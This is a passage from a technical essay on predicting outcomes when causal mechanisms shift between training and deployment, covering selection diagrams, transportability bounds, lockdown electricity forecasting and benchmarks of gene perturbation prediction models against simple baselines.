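The old predictor's mean squared error is the square of its average error plus the variance of its residuals, so 37 is 6² + 1 and 18 is 2² + 14. A new intercept removes the squared term. When X3 drops to zero, this removes all the error that the change caused, and the predictor becomes more accurate than it was in training because X3 no longer adds variation that the predictor can't capture.

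When X2 stops acting, the analyst has to remove its term as well as change the intercept, because otherwise the formula still raises its prediction by 2 for every extra unit of X2. When X4 starts acting, a new intercept is the best correction possible with the old inputs. X4 accounts for 4 of the remaining error of 14, and the analyst would have to measure X4 and learn its coefficient to bring the error back to 10.

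The errors are the same size overall whether X2 has stopped acting or X4 has started. But the residuals fall by 2 for every extra unit of X2 if X2 has stopped, and are unrelated to X2 if X4 has started. With 40 labelled cases from the deployment environment, the slope of the residuals on X2 has a standard error of about 0.5 or 0.6, so the analyst could usually tell which change occurred. The average error is a less reliable guide, because if X2 had a mean of zero, the predictions would still be correct on average after it stopped acting.

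### Causes that never varied in training

Suppose X2 had been 1 for everybody in the training data. The best predictor would then be x1 + 8, where the 8 includes 2 from X2 and 6 from X3. A formula with a coefficient of b on X2 and an intercept of 8 − b fits the training data equally well for any b, so the data can't be used to choose between values of b. If X2 rises to 3 at deployment, the right prediction is x1 + 12, but b = 0 gives x1 + 8 and b = 5 gives x1 + 18.

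A cause that varied only a little is nearly as bad. With n training cases, the standard error of the coefficient on X2 is about √(10 / (n·variance of X2)). For 1,000 cases this is 0.1 if X2 has a variance of 1, but 1.0 if it has a variance of 0.01, and it grows without limit as the variance approaches zero. Many programs drop a constant column or give it a coefficient of zero, but this is a convention and not an estimate. (Biologists face a related problem when they try to predict the effect of switching off a gene that no experiment has switched off before.)

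The grace period for student loans was a different problem, because missed payments varied widely among borrowers and their effect later changed.

### How causes combine

Even a well-estimated effect may not carry over if it depends on which other causes are acting. In the three-cause example the effects are additive, so the coefficients on X1 and X3 stay the same when X2 stops acting. If the outcome had depended on the product of X1 and X2, the slope on X1 would also have changed.

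This is harder with probabilities, because they can't add up to more than 1. Suppose background causes alone produce an outcome with probability 0.2, and adding another cause raises the probability to 0.6. If that cause stops acting, the probability goes back to 0.2. The analyst can predict this without further assumptions, because the training data include cases without the cause. But if the background causes disappear and the other cause remains, the analyst has to predict something nobody has observed.

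The simple difference suggests a probability of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Another rule treats the background and the cause as independent, with either one able to produce the outcome by itself. The outcome then fails to occur only if both fail to produce it. With p for the probability that the cause succeeds,

1 − 0.6 = (1 − 0.2)·(1 − p), so p = (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5

The psychologist Patricia Cheng proposed this measure in 1997 and called it causal power. It is higher than the simple difference because the background already produced the outcome in 20% of cases, and the cause could have no visible effect in those cases.

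A third possibility is that the cause triples whatever risk is already there, as a spark is dangerous only where there is gas. All three rules fit the training data perfectly, but they give very different answers when the background changes:

| Background alone | Simple difference | Independent causes | Constant ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 (training) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.85 | 2.1 |

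Two of the predictions in the last row are impossible as probabilities, but that doesn't make the independent-causes rule right in general. Even if either cause is enough by itself, the same people may be susceptible to both. If everyone the background affects is also susceptible to the other cause, that cause alone would produce the outcome with probability 0.6. If the two groups don't overlap, the probability is 0.4, the same as the simple difference.

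### Diagrams of what may differ

An analyst therefore needs a way to write down which mechanisms may have changed and to work out what follows. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) use selection diagrams for this in *External Validity*. The analyst draws the causal graph that two populations share, then adds a square node, S, with an arrow to each variable whose mechanism may differ between them. An analyst who leaves out an arrow is claiming that the variable's mechanism is the same in both populations. A result is transportable if the analyst can compute its value in the new population from the diagram, the old results and any data from the new population.

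Their main example is a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older. If S points only to age, written z, the formula is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

Here do(x) means that an intervention sets the treatment to x, and the star marks New York. Suppose the treatment raises recovery by 10 points in younger people and 30 points in older people. If a fifth of people in Los Angeles are older, the average effect there is 14 points. If half of people in New York are older, the average effect there is 20 points.

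The diagram has to come from knowledge of the populations. Suppose the researchers in the example had recorded language skills instead of age. These skills improve with age but do not affect recovery, and they differ between the two cities. The result from Los Angeles applies unchanged if New Yorkers are the same age but learn the language earlier, but not if they are older. Both explanations are consistent with the same data on treatment, skills and recovery.

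When S points to the outcome itself, very little carries over. In the simplest diagram, X → Y ← S, the old data don't help an analyst learn the relationship between X and Y in the new population, because the diagram places no limit on how the equation for Y might have changed. The analyst can learn it only from outcomes in the new population. A cause that stops acting is also awkward to draw, since its arrow belongs in the old population's graph but not in the new one's. Pearl and Bareinboim set this case aside in a footnote. An analyst can keep the arrow and mark the outcome's mechanism as different, but then the diagram no longer shows that only one cause was affected.

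More carries over if the analyst can divide the mechanism into steps. In the student-loan case, the link from missed payments to credit reports changed, but the effect of reports on scores did not. Suppose that a reported delinquency lowers a score by 100 points on average, and that missed payments affect scores only through reports. A missed payment then lowers a score by an average of 100 points when all missed payments are reported, 50 when half are, and 0 when none are. A lender could update its predictions by checking what share of missed payments appears on reports, without waiting for new scores. It would still need an estimate of the 100-point effect, for example from other kinds of loan.

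### Using the rule as well as the diagram

Pearl and Bareinboim note that assumptions about how causes combine can permit further conclusions. Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, illustrate this with a deliberately artificial trial of Russian roulette, in which the mechanism behind death differs between two cities. In Los Angeles, 17.5% of the people assigned to play die, compared with 1% of the others. In New York, 5% die without the game. An ordinary selection diagram has an arrow from S to death, so it supports no conclusion about the game's effect in New York.

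Their finer diagram separates the game from other causes of death and assumes that only the other causes differ between cities. Either one is enough to kill, and they act independently. The probability that the game kills someone who would otherwise have survived is

(0.175 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01) = 1/6

which is the chance of hitting the one loaded chamber out of six. This is the same formula as causal power. The predicted death rate in New York is 0.05 + 0.95/6, or 20.8%.

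The calculation also assumes that the treatment never prevents the outcome, which is obvious for Russian roulette but not for most drugs. Without it, Cinelli and Pearl can still put the death rate between 16.8% and 20.8%. The range is narrow because the death rates without the game differ by only 4 points. In the earlier example, where the background falls from 0.2 to zero, the range is 0.5 to 0.75. The upper limit applies if the cause protects everyone whom the background would have affected. The observed 60% must then all come from the other 80% of people, whose rate is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

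A trial in another city can test the assumptions. If 10% of people in Chicago died without the game and 25% with it, the two trials together would imply that the game kills one in six people who would otherwise survive, and saves nobody. If 5% died without it and 25% with it, the equations would give a negative probability of being saved, so at least one assumption must be false.

Cinelli and Pearl applied the method to trials of vitamin A supplements for children. In Aceh, Indonesia, 1.06% of the control group and 0.78% of the treated group died. In West Java, 4.6% of the control group died. Cinelli and Pearl assumed that the supplement prevents the same share of deaths in both places, and predicted a death rate of 3.3% among treated children in West Java. The actual rate was 3.2%.

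This result is encouraging, but it is a weak test of the rule because the 95% interval for the prediction was wide, from 2.5% to 4.4%. Subtracting the difference found in Aceh from the control rate in West Java gives 4.3%, which is further from the truth but still inside that interval. The method would fail in a place where many children die from causes that vitamin A can't prevent, such as accidents, because the supplement would then prevent a smaller share of deaths. Cinelli and Pearl warn against applying the results where measles and diarrhoea are not the main causes of death.

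### Bounds on the error

Even if the assumptions do not determine a single answer, they may still limit how large a predictor's error can be. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, look for the largest error possible in any deployment environment consistent with the training data and the selection diagram. They call a quantity partially transportable if the analyst can compute such an upper limit. More training data does not remove the uncertainty, because several deployment environments remain possible however well one knows the training environments.

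They also give an algorithm for finding the predictor with the smallest worst-case error:

1. Start with any predictor.
2. Among the environments that the assumptions allow, find the one where this predictor has the largest error.
3. Generate data from that environment and add them to a collection.
4. Train a new predictor to minimise its largest error across the collection.
5. Repeat until the search finds no environment that is noticeably worse than those already in the collection.

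To see how this works, suppose in the three-cause example that X2 may have stopped acting and everything else is the same. The old predictor's error is 10 if X2 still acts and 18 if it has stopped. Its worst environment is therefore one where X2 has stopped acting, and training on that environment gives x1 + 6. That predictor does badly where X2 still acts, so the next round adds such an environment. The predictor x1 + x2 + 6, with half the original coefficient on X2, has an error of 12 in both environments, and no other weight on X2 gives a smaller worst-case error. Compared with the old predictor, its error is 2 higher if X2 still acts and 6 lower if X2 has stopped.

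Their method for calculating the limits relies on the fact that a mechanism relating yes-or-no variables can be reduced to a few types of response. If X is the only measured cause of Y, there are four types: Y is always 0, always 1, always equal to X, or always the opposite of X. The hidden causes matter only through how common each type is and how the types are related to X. For small problems, finding the worst case is then a linear optimisation problem, which a computer can solve exactly. For larger ones, Jalaldoust and colleagues use neural networks and search for the worst case by gradient-based optimisation.

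In one of their examples, the mechanism of the outcome, Y, changes. X and Y share a hidden cause. At deployment, Y has the same mechanism as in one training environment, and X has the same mechanism as in the other. A classifier that always predicts that Y is the opposite of X has an error of about 11% in one training environment and 6% in the other. They report that its error at deployment can't exceed 18%, and that no other classifier has a lower limit.

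The limit of 18% appears to be far too low. According to the equations, Y is 1 in 23% of cases in the environment that shares Y's mechanism, and X is 1 in 14% of cases in the one that shares X's mechanism. The data are consistent with X having no effect on Y and being related to it only through the hidden cause. At deployment, the 14% of cases where X is 1 could then all be among the 23% where Y is 1. The classifier would be wrong about all of these, and also about the 77% of cases where both are 0, so its error would be 91%. The theorem is about the true maximum, but a gradient-based search can stop before reaching it, and the calculated limit then makes a predictor look safer than it is.

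The search is still useful for exposing weaknesses, since any bad environment it finds could occur under the assumptions. On Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label may change but the link between digit and label does not, it found environments where the error was 95% for ordinary training, 90% for worst-environment training and 65% for invariant risk minimisation. Random guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained with the full algorithm had a worst-case error of about 25%, the same as one given only grey images. Unlike the other methods, the algorithm was given information about which mechanism might change.

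### When only a few mechanisms change

Without such information, an analyst might rely on the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which is that a change in the data usually comes from changes in a few mechanisms. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, use it to find the causal graph. In the earlier example of altitude and temperature in two countries, the distribution of altitude differs, but the temperature at a given altitude is the same. If the analyst wrongly treats temperature as the cause, both the distribution of temperature and the altitude at a given temperature appear to differ. The analyst would therefore choose the direction that requires fewer changes, which is from altitude to temperature.

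With more variables, Perry and colleagues count how many mechanisms would have to differ between each pair of environments under each possible graph, and choose the graph with the lowest total. They prove that the true graph always has the lowest total under their assumptions, and that with enough sparsely changing environments it is very likely to be the only graph that does. Comparing pairs matters because small changes accumulate across environments. If each of ten hospitals has changed a different mechanism, all ten mechanisms differ somewhere in the pooled data, even though any two hospitals differ in only two.

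Sparse changes can also reduce the need for labelled data, especially when the outcome's own mechanism has not changed. If a new version of a drug has a different effect on cholesterol, but cholesterol affects heart disease as before, researchers can learn the new effect from cholesterol measurements, without waiting to see who develops heart disease.

If the outcome's mechanism changed, the hypothesis helps much less, because it does not imply that most of the outcome's equation is still right. That conclusion requires the stronger assumption that only one or two terms have changed. In the three-cause example, refitting the intercept and both slopes on n labelled cases adds about 30/n to the error. If the analyst knows that only the coefficient on X2 can have changed, refitting it alone adds about 10/n, so a third as many cases give the same added error. With 50 inputs, refitting everything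 would take about 51 times as many cases as refitting one coefficient.

An analyst who doesn't know which cause was affected needs more cases than that, but perhaps not many more. If the analyst knows that exactly one of 50 causes has switched off, there are 50 candidate predictors, each the old formula with one cause's contribution removed. The number of labelled cases needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates, as in the work of Kostin and colleagues on choosing between finished predictors.

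Other methods make different assumptions about how mechanisms change. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains*, assume that the outcome's mechanism drifts over time in a pattern that a neural network can learn. If a coefficient has fallen from 2.0 to 1.8 to 1.6, such a method might predict 1.4 for the next period. It could not predict that a coefficient which has always been 2 will suddenly become 0. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, rule out the problem by assuming that environments differ through hidden causes and do not directly alter the relationship between inputs and outcome, which they describe as a standard condition in their field.

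### Electricity demand under lockdown

The lockdowns of 2020 changed a cause of electricity demand that had never varied in the training data. Electricity companies forecast demand from the weather, the calendar and recent demand, and their training data included no period when a government had closed most businesses. Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020) report in *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* that the California grid operator's forecasts were 1.28% too high in April 2019 and 5.39% too high in April 2020, after residents had spent a month at home. The German forecasts went from 3.51% too low to 2.49% too high, so the average error became smaller but changed direction.

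Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) give a more detailed account in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*. They trained a model on half-hourly French electricity demand from 2012 to August 2019. The model adds up separate effects of temperature, time of year, day of the week, and demand one day and one week earlier. The table gives its average error as a percentage of demand, along with the errors after several attempts to repair it.

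| Forecast | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Corrected for recent errors | 1.34% | 4.28% | 2.65% |
| Adaptive model | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Adaptive model, told of the lockdown | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Changes copied from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Weighted combination of forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

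The standard model kept predicting too much demand, and its error more than tripled in the first month. It would probably have done worse without recent demand as an input, since yesterday's demand is a proxy for whatever is keeping people at home. Correcting the forecasts for recent errors, which is similar to updating the intercept, helped only a little. The lockdown had changed the level of demand and also made each day's pattern resemble a Saturday's.

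The adaptive model multiplies each of the standard model's effects by a factor, and adjusts these factors after every new observation. It normally adjusts them slowly to avoid overreacting to noise. When Obst and colleagues allowed for a possible jump in the factors on 16 March, the model's error in the first month fell from 3.66% to 2.73%. Knowing the date of the change therefore helped, even without knowing its effect. This approach depends on seeing outcomes almost immediately, so a hospital that predicts five-year survival couldn't repair its model this way.

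Obst and colleagues used data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier, to improve their forecasts from the first day. They measured how the coefficients of an Italian model had changed, scaled these changes to the size of French demand, and added them to the French coefficients. On the first two days, the typical error was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the standard model. But the method assumed that lockdown would change demand in the same way in both countries. Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and from mid-April the copied changes made forecasts about twice as bad as having no correction.

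Adjusting all of the French coefficients with a few steps of gradient descent gave errors of 2.78% and 1.80%. Only the coefficients on earlier demand moved noticeably. This seems to support the idea that few parts of a mechanism change at once, but it may be partly due to the method. Gradient descent tends to move the coefficients on inputs with large values first, and earlier demand is measured in tens of thousands of megawatts.

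After a lockdown, forecasters could estimate its effect. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) describes a model that was given the lockdown dates in hindsight. The model estimated that lockdowns reduced demand by 5.6 gigawatts in France and 3.3 in Germany, but it still had trouble capturing the sudden break.

Data on people's movements show how much behaviour changed during a lockdown, which a yes-or-no variable cannot. Chen and colleagues proposed using such data as an input. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) reports that this input reduced a neural network's error by 3.38%, more than electricity prices or COVID-19 case counts did. The correction still had to be fitted to forecast errors from the lockdown itself, though only a few were needed.

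## How well do models predict the effects of genes never perturbed in training?

Lockdowns are rare, so they provide little evidence about how well prediction methods cope with new causes in general. Cell biology allows a much larger test. In a dish of similar cells growing undisturbed, the average activity of each gene stays about the same, and the effect of a cause that doesn't vary can't be determined without further assumptions. Laboratories can now change thousands of genes, one at a time, and measure how the other genes respond. Researchers can then fit a model to some of these experiments and test its predictions on the rest.

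### The experiments

A gene is active when the cell copies it into RNA, and researchers measure its activity by counting the copies. One version of CRISPR lowers a gene's activity, which biologists call a knockdown, and another raises it. Perturb-seq makes many such changes in a pool of cells, then reads each cell's RNA separately. Averaging the cells that received the same change gives one row of data for each perturbed gene, with a column for every measured gene. The perturbed gene is the cause, and the changes in the other genes' activity are the outcomes.

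Much of the research uses data from two sets of experiments. Replogle and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*, knocked down genes in K562, a leukaemia cell line, and RPE1, a retinal cell line. Norman and colleagues (2019) raised the activity of single genes and pairs of genes in K562.

These data support three prediction tasks. For an unseen pair, a model must predict the combined effect of changing two genes, usually after training on each change alone. Predicting the effect of an unseen gene is harder, because the training data contain no example of it. For an unseen cell type, the training data may include the same gene perturbed in other cells, and the model must predict whether the effect carries over. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) treats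 transfer to new groups of cells as a separate problem from predicting unseen genes. On four datasets, its simple method did at least as well as neural networks at this transfer.

### Why predicting no change can look accurate

Some genes are always far more active than others, and most perturbations alter these levels only slightly. A model that predicts no change at all therefore gets the general pattern right. Gao (2026), in *The Delta Gap*, gives typical figures for the Replogle data. The usual activity of genes has a standard deviation of about 0.8 across genes, and the changes have one of about 0.05. If the changes are unrelated to the usual levels, the correlation between the usual levels and the levels after a perturbation is

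0.8 / √(0.8² + 0.05²) = 0.998

This score doesn't measure how well the model predicts the effect of the perturbation. One can measure that by subtracting the usual levels from both the prediction and the result, then correlating the two changes.

Gao tested GEARS, a neural network that uses a catalogue of gene functions to predict the effects of perturbing unseen genes. On 509 unseen knockdowns in K562 cells, its predictions had a correlation of 0.977 with total gene activity but only 0.076 with the change in activity. A baseline that predicts the average change in the training data for every gene scored 0.267 on the change.

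Predicting the average change across the training knockdowns works because different knockdowns have some effects in common. If a shared response accounts for a fraction s of the variance in the changes, predicting it perfectly gives a correlation of √s, so a share of about 7% is enough for a score of 0.267. Correlation with the change can therefore also reward a model that uses no information about the particular gene.

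The low scores are partly due to noise. Gao used only 30 cells for each perturbation because of limited computer memory, and the changes measured from those cells correlated at 0.66 with those from the full data. A model that predicted the full-data changes perfectly would therefore have scored about 0.66, which is a fairer standard than 1. GEARS still scored far below that.

GEARS scored poorly partly because of its training objective. When Gao added a training penalty for poor correlation between predicted and measured changes, the score rose from 0.076 to 0.179. Gao then added a penalty for underestimating the largest changes and used the measured changes for similar training genes, which together raised the score to 0.261, about level with the average-change baseline.

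### Deep learning against simple baselines

The best-known comparison is by Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They tested GEARS, another neural network called CPA, and five foundation models, which are large networks first trained on a broad collection of data, here often millions of cells. Two of the foundation models, scGPT and scFoundation, were presented as able to predict the effects of perturbations. The other three were not designed for this task, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues added a linear step to turn their output into predictions. They also asked the models' developers to check the code.

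For unseen pairs they used Norman's data on 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and had to predict the other half. The main baseline adds up the two separate changes:

prediction = (level with A changed) + (level with B changed) − (usual level)

The levels are logarithms, so adding the changes multiplies the ratios. If A alone doubles a gene's activity and B alone triples it, the baseline predicts a sixfold increase. The baseline uses no data on pairs, yet all seven models had substantially larger errors than it did over the 1,000 most active genes, averaged over five random splits.

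The additive baseline sums the effects of perturbing each gene alone, so it can't predict interactions, where the effect of perturbing both genes differs from that sum. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a perturbed pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. The most common kind was buffering, where the joint effect is weaker than the sum. Synergy, where it is stronger, made up only 0.6% of the combinations. None of the models found interactions better than a baseline that always predicts no change. That baseline can find buffering because it predicts a weaker effect than the sum wherever the sum is large, but it can never find synergy. The neural networks rarely predicted synergy either, and they were usually wrong when they did.

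This matters to anyone using such models to search for unusual combinations, because a pair of genes is worth testing in the laboratory mainly when its combined effect differs from the sum of the two individual effects. In *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, Roohani, Huang and Leskovec (2024) used GEARS to map interactions among all 5,151 pairs of 102 genes. Most of those pairs had never been measured.

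For unseen genes, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used Replogle's two cell lines and a smaller K562 dataset. One baseline was again the average over the training perturbations. The other was a linear model,

Y ≈ G·W·Pᵀ + b

where Y contains the measured activity, b is the average for each measured gene, and W is fitted to the data. Each row of G summarises in ten numbers how a measured gene responded to the training perturbations. The model describes a perturbed gene, in P, by the same ten numbers. It can therefore make a prediction for a gene that nobody perturbed, as long as that gene responded when researchers perturbed others. The underlying assumption is that genes that respond alike also have similar effects.

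No neural network consistently beat either baseline. For most measured genes, the predictions of scGPT and two other foundation models did not vary with the perturbed gene. Wong, Hill and Moccia independently reported that a simple baseline outperformed leading deep learning models (*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, 2025).

The linear model did consistently better than everything else in the comparison when it took P from another perturbation experiment, so that the effect of knocking down a gene in K562 could help predict the effect of knocking it down in RPE1. The gene is then not fully unseen, because its knockdown was measured in the other experiment, which for the smaller dataset used the same cell line. When the linear model instead used what scGPT and scFoundation had learned from ordinary cells, it beat the average but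 did not consistently beat the plain linear model.

### The dispute over metrics

Critics replied that the tests were flawed. Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, argue that the usual scores reward a model for predicting the dataset average when the control cells are biased or few genes respond. They propose giving more weight to the genes that a perturbation changes most. With this weighting, and scores calibrated against good and bad baselines, predicting the average scores at the bottom of the scale and informative models score higher. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller and colleagues, 2025) also attributes the negative results largely to the metrics.

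Palla explains in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded* that the good baseline comes from resampling real cells that received the perturbation, so it indicates how well a model could do given the noise. Without it, nobody can tell whether a low score reflects a bad model or a noisy experiment. The weights, however, come from the observed result, so they penalise a model only slightly for predicting changes in genes that did not respond. These false positives would matter to someone choosing which genes to study further.

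Another proposal, from *Systema* (Viñas Torné and colleagues, 2025), is to measure changes from the average perturbed cell instead of from untreated cells. Slides from a 2025 workshop at EMBL, a European molecular biology laboratory, describe this as measuring how good a prediction is relative to the other perturbations. A model that always predicts the average gets no credit under this score. However, *Systema* also found that simple averages performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets.

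Both sides can be partly right, because a prediction can contain real information and still have a larger error than the average. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring Dense Response Contrasts to Distinguish Unseen Perturbations*, show how. They split each measured change into the gene's average change over all perturbations and a contrast, which is the part specific to one perturbation. The mean squared error is then

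(error in the averages) + σ²·(1 − ρ²) + σ²·(η − ρ)²

where σ² is the variance of the true contrasts, ρ is the correlation between predicted and true contrasts, and η is the size of the predicted contrasts relative to the true ones. Predicting no contrast gives an error of σ² from the last two terms. A model does better than this only if η is less than 2ρ. With a correlation of 0.3, for example, predicted contrasts more than 0.6 times as large as the real ones do more harm than good.

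The table shows the paper's results for 1,264 unseen knockdowns in four cell lines. RELAY is the paper's own method. PertOmni averages the measured responses to similar training perturbations, and PerturbDiff and STATE are neural networks.

| Method | Mean squared error (×1,000) | ρ | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| RELAY | 4.85 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| PertOmni | 5.16 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Average change | 6.15 | – | 0 |
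| PerturbDiff | 6.32 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| STATE | 6.50 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| GEARS | 6.85 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| No change | 7.91 | – | 0 |

All three neural networks had larger errors than simply predicting the average, although their contrasts correlated positively with the true ones. When Zheng and colleagues corrected the averages and rescaled the contrasts, using the test results to find the best scale, the errors fell to between 5.6 and 6.0. The networks had therefore learned something about individual genes, but their contrasts were too large. This supports both the critics' view that these models aren't useless and the original finding that, without correction, they predict less accurately than an average.

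*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026), a review, concludes that "the jury is still out" and that the metric should depend on the intended use. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* (2026) recommends a different baseline for each task. The decisive baseline is the sum of the single effects for pairs of genes, and the average or no change where effects are small.

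### Borrowing from related genes

RELAY succeeds without a neural network that generates the whole response. It predicts the contrasts for an unseen gene as follows:

1. For each measured gene, compute its average change over the training perturbations and subtract it, which leaves the contrasts.
2. Describe each perturbed gene by its known functions and interaction partners in five biological databases, and compute how similar the unseen gene is to each training gene.
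3. Predict the contrasts of the unseen gene as a weighted combination of the training contrasts. Similar genes get more weight, several near-duplicates share theirs, and a penalty shrinks everything towards zero.
4. Add the average change back.

If only one training gene is related to the unseen gene, their similarity is 0.6 and the penalty is 1, then the training gene's weight is 0.6/(1 + 1) = 0.3. A contrast of −2 in the training gene then gives a prediction of −0.6 for the unseen gene. If the databases contain nothing about the unseen gene, all the weights are zero and the method predicts the average.

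Related genes can also push a measured gene in opposite directions. Contrasts of 2 and −2 would cancel out, even though both are evidence that the measured gene will respond. RELAY therefore predicts the size of the response separately, ignoring its sign. A small neural network uses this predicted size to predict whether a measured gene changes at all.

Zheng and colleagues tested these decisions on PerturbQA, a benchmark of questions about whether a knockdown changes a given gene and, if so, in which direction. They scored methods by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer. An answer such as "unchanged" has a high F1 score only if the method finds most of the cases where it is true and is usually right when it gives that answer. Always answering "unchanged" would be right about 86% of the time on this benchmark but would have a macro-F1 of only 0.46.

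The baseline gives each measured gene its most common answer in training, regardless of which gene is perturbed. Sun, Zhu and Chen (2026) study a similar majority vote in *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*. The baseline scored 0.881 on whether a gene changes, and RELAY scored 0.894. The two differed on 5% of the answers; RELAY was right on 2.7% and the baseline on 2.4%. RELAY's advantage was larger in distinguishing between the effects of different perturbations on the same measured gene, which the baseline cannot do because it gives the same answer for all of them. With equal weight on both possible answers, RELAY was right 66% of the time about whether a gene changes and 77% of the time about the direction.

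In these tests, RELAY was trained on each cell line separately, so its training data contained no knockdowns of the test genes. The results are fairly strong evidence that the effects of knocking down an unseen gene are partly predictable, although RELAY's predicted contrasts account for less than a quarter of the variance in the real ones.

### Moving to another cell line

The evidence on new cell lines is harder to interpret. Gao reports transferring a model from K562 to A549, a lung cancer cell line, with no further training. Predicted and observed changes correlated at 0.328 for the model trained to match changes, 0.158 for GEARS and 0.070 for the average-change baseline. The test covered 741 measured genes but only eight conditions, involving five perturbed genes. The conditions were not independent, since they included PLK4 and STIL both separately and together. All five genes had also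 been perturbed in training.

A more basic problem is that the supposed new cell line was the same cell line. The data are Norman's, and both Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues and *Predicting cellular responses to complex perturbations in high-throughput screens*, which introduced CPA, identify those cells as K562. The test instead changed the type of perturbation, from lowering a gene's activity to raising it.

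That makes the positive correlation puzzling. If lowering PLK4 raises another gene, raising PLK4 should usually lower it, so a correct prediction for the knockdown would tend to have the wrong sign here. Gao gave the models the knockdown unchanged. The correlation could reflect stress responses that occur in both cases, or differences between the two experiments, but eight conditions are too few to tell.

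Zheng and colleagues trained RELAY on three cell lines (K562, HepG2 and Jurkat) and predicted the effects of knockdowns in a fourth, RPE1, for which the method had only unperturbed cells. RELAY predicted whether each measured gene would be unchanged, go up or go down, with a macro-F1 of 0.760, compared with 0.684 for giving each gene its most common answer in the other lines. Almost all of the gain came from the genes that went up or down.

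Some test questions covered pairs of genes that had appeared in training for another cell line, because the benchmark separates training and test genes only within each line. For 1,511 of the 37,942 questions about RPE1 (4%), the training labels included the answer for the same perturbed gene and measured gene in another line. The measured gene changed in 1,079 of these, which is a fifth of all the RPE1 questions where it changed. Without these questions, the scores fell to 0.718 and 0.655, so RELAY kept most of its lead.

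This check removes the repeated answers, but 82% to 96% of the test genes in each of the four lines had still been perturbed in the training data of at least one other line. RELAY also learns from the measured changes of thousands of genes that have no label in the benchmark. For most RPE1 questions, it could therefore use the effects of the same knockdown in other cells. The result is good evidence that known effects carry over to a new cell line, but it isn't a test of unseen genes in an unseen cell line.

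When a question was repeated across the four cell lines, copying the answer from another line was right 95% of the time about whether a gene changed and 98% of the time about the direction. The benchmark favours large, clear changes, so weaker effects may be less consistent between lines. Still, the mechanisms appear similar enough in different cells for measured effects to be worth reusing.

### Similarity, prior knowledge or causal structure?

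RELAY's success could come from biological knowledge, measured responses, or both. A method might also learn a causal structure (which genes act on which) and use it to predict the effect of a new perturbation. Zheng and colleagues ran several tests that help distinguish these explanations.

Their clearest test used SUMMER, a method that gives a language model descriptions of the genes and the results of about a dozen related knockdowns. The table shows the accuracy of predicting the direction of change across different perturbations for the same measured gene, where guessing scores 50%.

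| What the language model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Descriptions and results | 70.2% |
| Results only | 68.9% |
| Descriptions only | 50.8% |
| Neither | 50.6% |

The biological descriptions were almost useless without the experimental results. But SUMMER had already used biological knowledge to select the related knockdowns. In another test, on Jurkat cells, swapping results between these knockdowns lowered accuracy from 67.0% to 62.2%, so it mattered which result belonged to which gene.

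The choice of knowledge also affected RELAY's accuracy on the direction, which fell by about 6 points when Zheng and colleagues replaced the five databases with a language model's numerical summaries of gene descriptions. Genes with high similarity under the database measure were more likely to have similar effects. In Gao's data, for example, knocking down either MED19 or MED27, which are both parts of the Mediator protein complex, lowers the activity of NPM1 and HSPD1. Anyone who knows that the two genes belong to the same complex, and has seen the effect of one, can make a reasonable guess about the other without knowing how Mediator affects NPM1.

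A causal graph can, in principle, be used to make predictions without such a neighbour. If A activates B and B represses C, knocking down A should lower B and so raise C. Zheng and colleagues tested this approach with four databases that record whether one gene or protein activates or inhibits another. They followed chains of up to three steps that ended in direct control of the measured gene. Where such chains existed, different chains led to opposite predictions in two thirds of cases. A majority vote among the chains gave an answer to only 10% of the questions about whether a gene would rise or fall, and was right 54% of the time. When all the chains had to agree, only 4% of the questions got an answer, and the answers were no better than guesses.

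This is evidence against predicting effects from today's databases, which omit the strength of each link and the cell type, but it doesn't show that a causal graph with those details would fail. AROMA, a language model trained to reason about biological mechanisms, had similar trouble predicting whether genes change. Its predictions matched each gene's usual answer 97% of the time, and when they differed, they were wrong more often than right.

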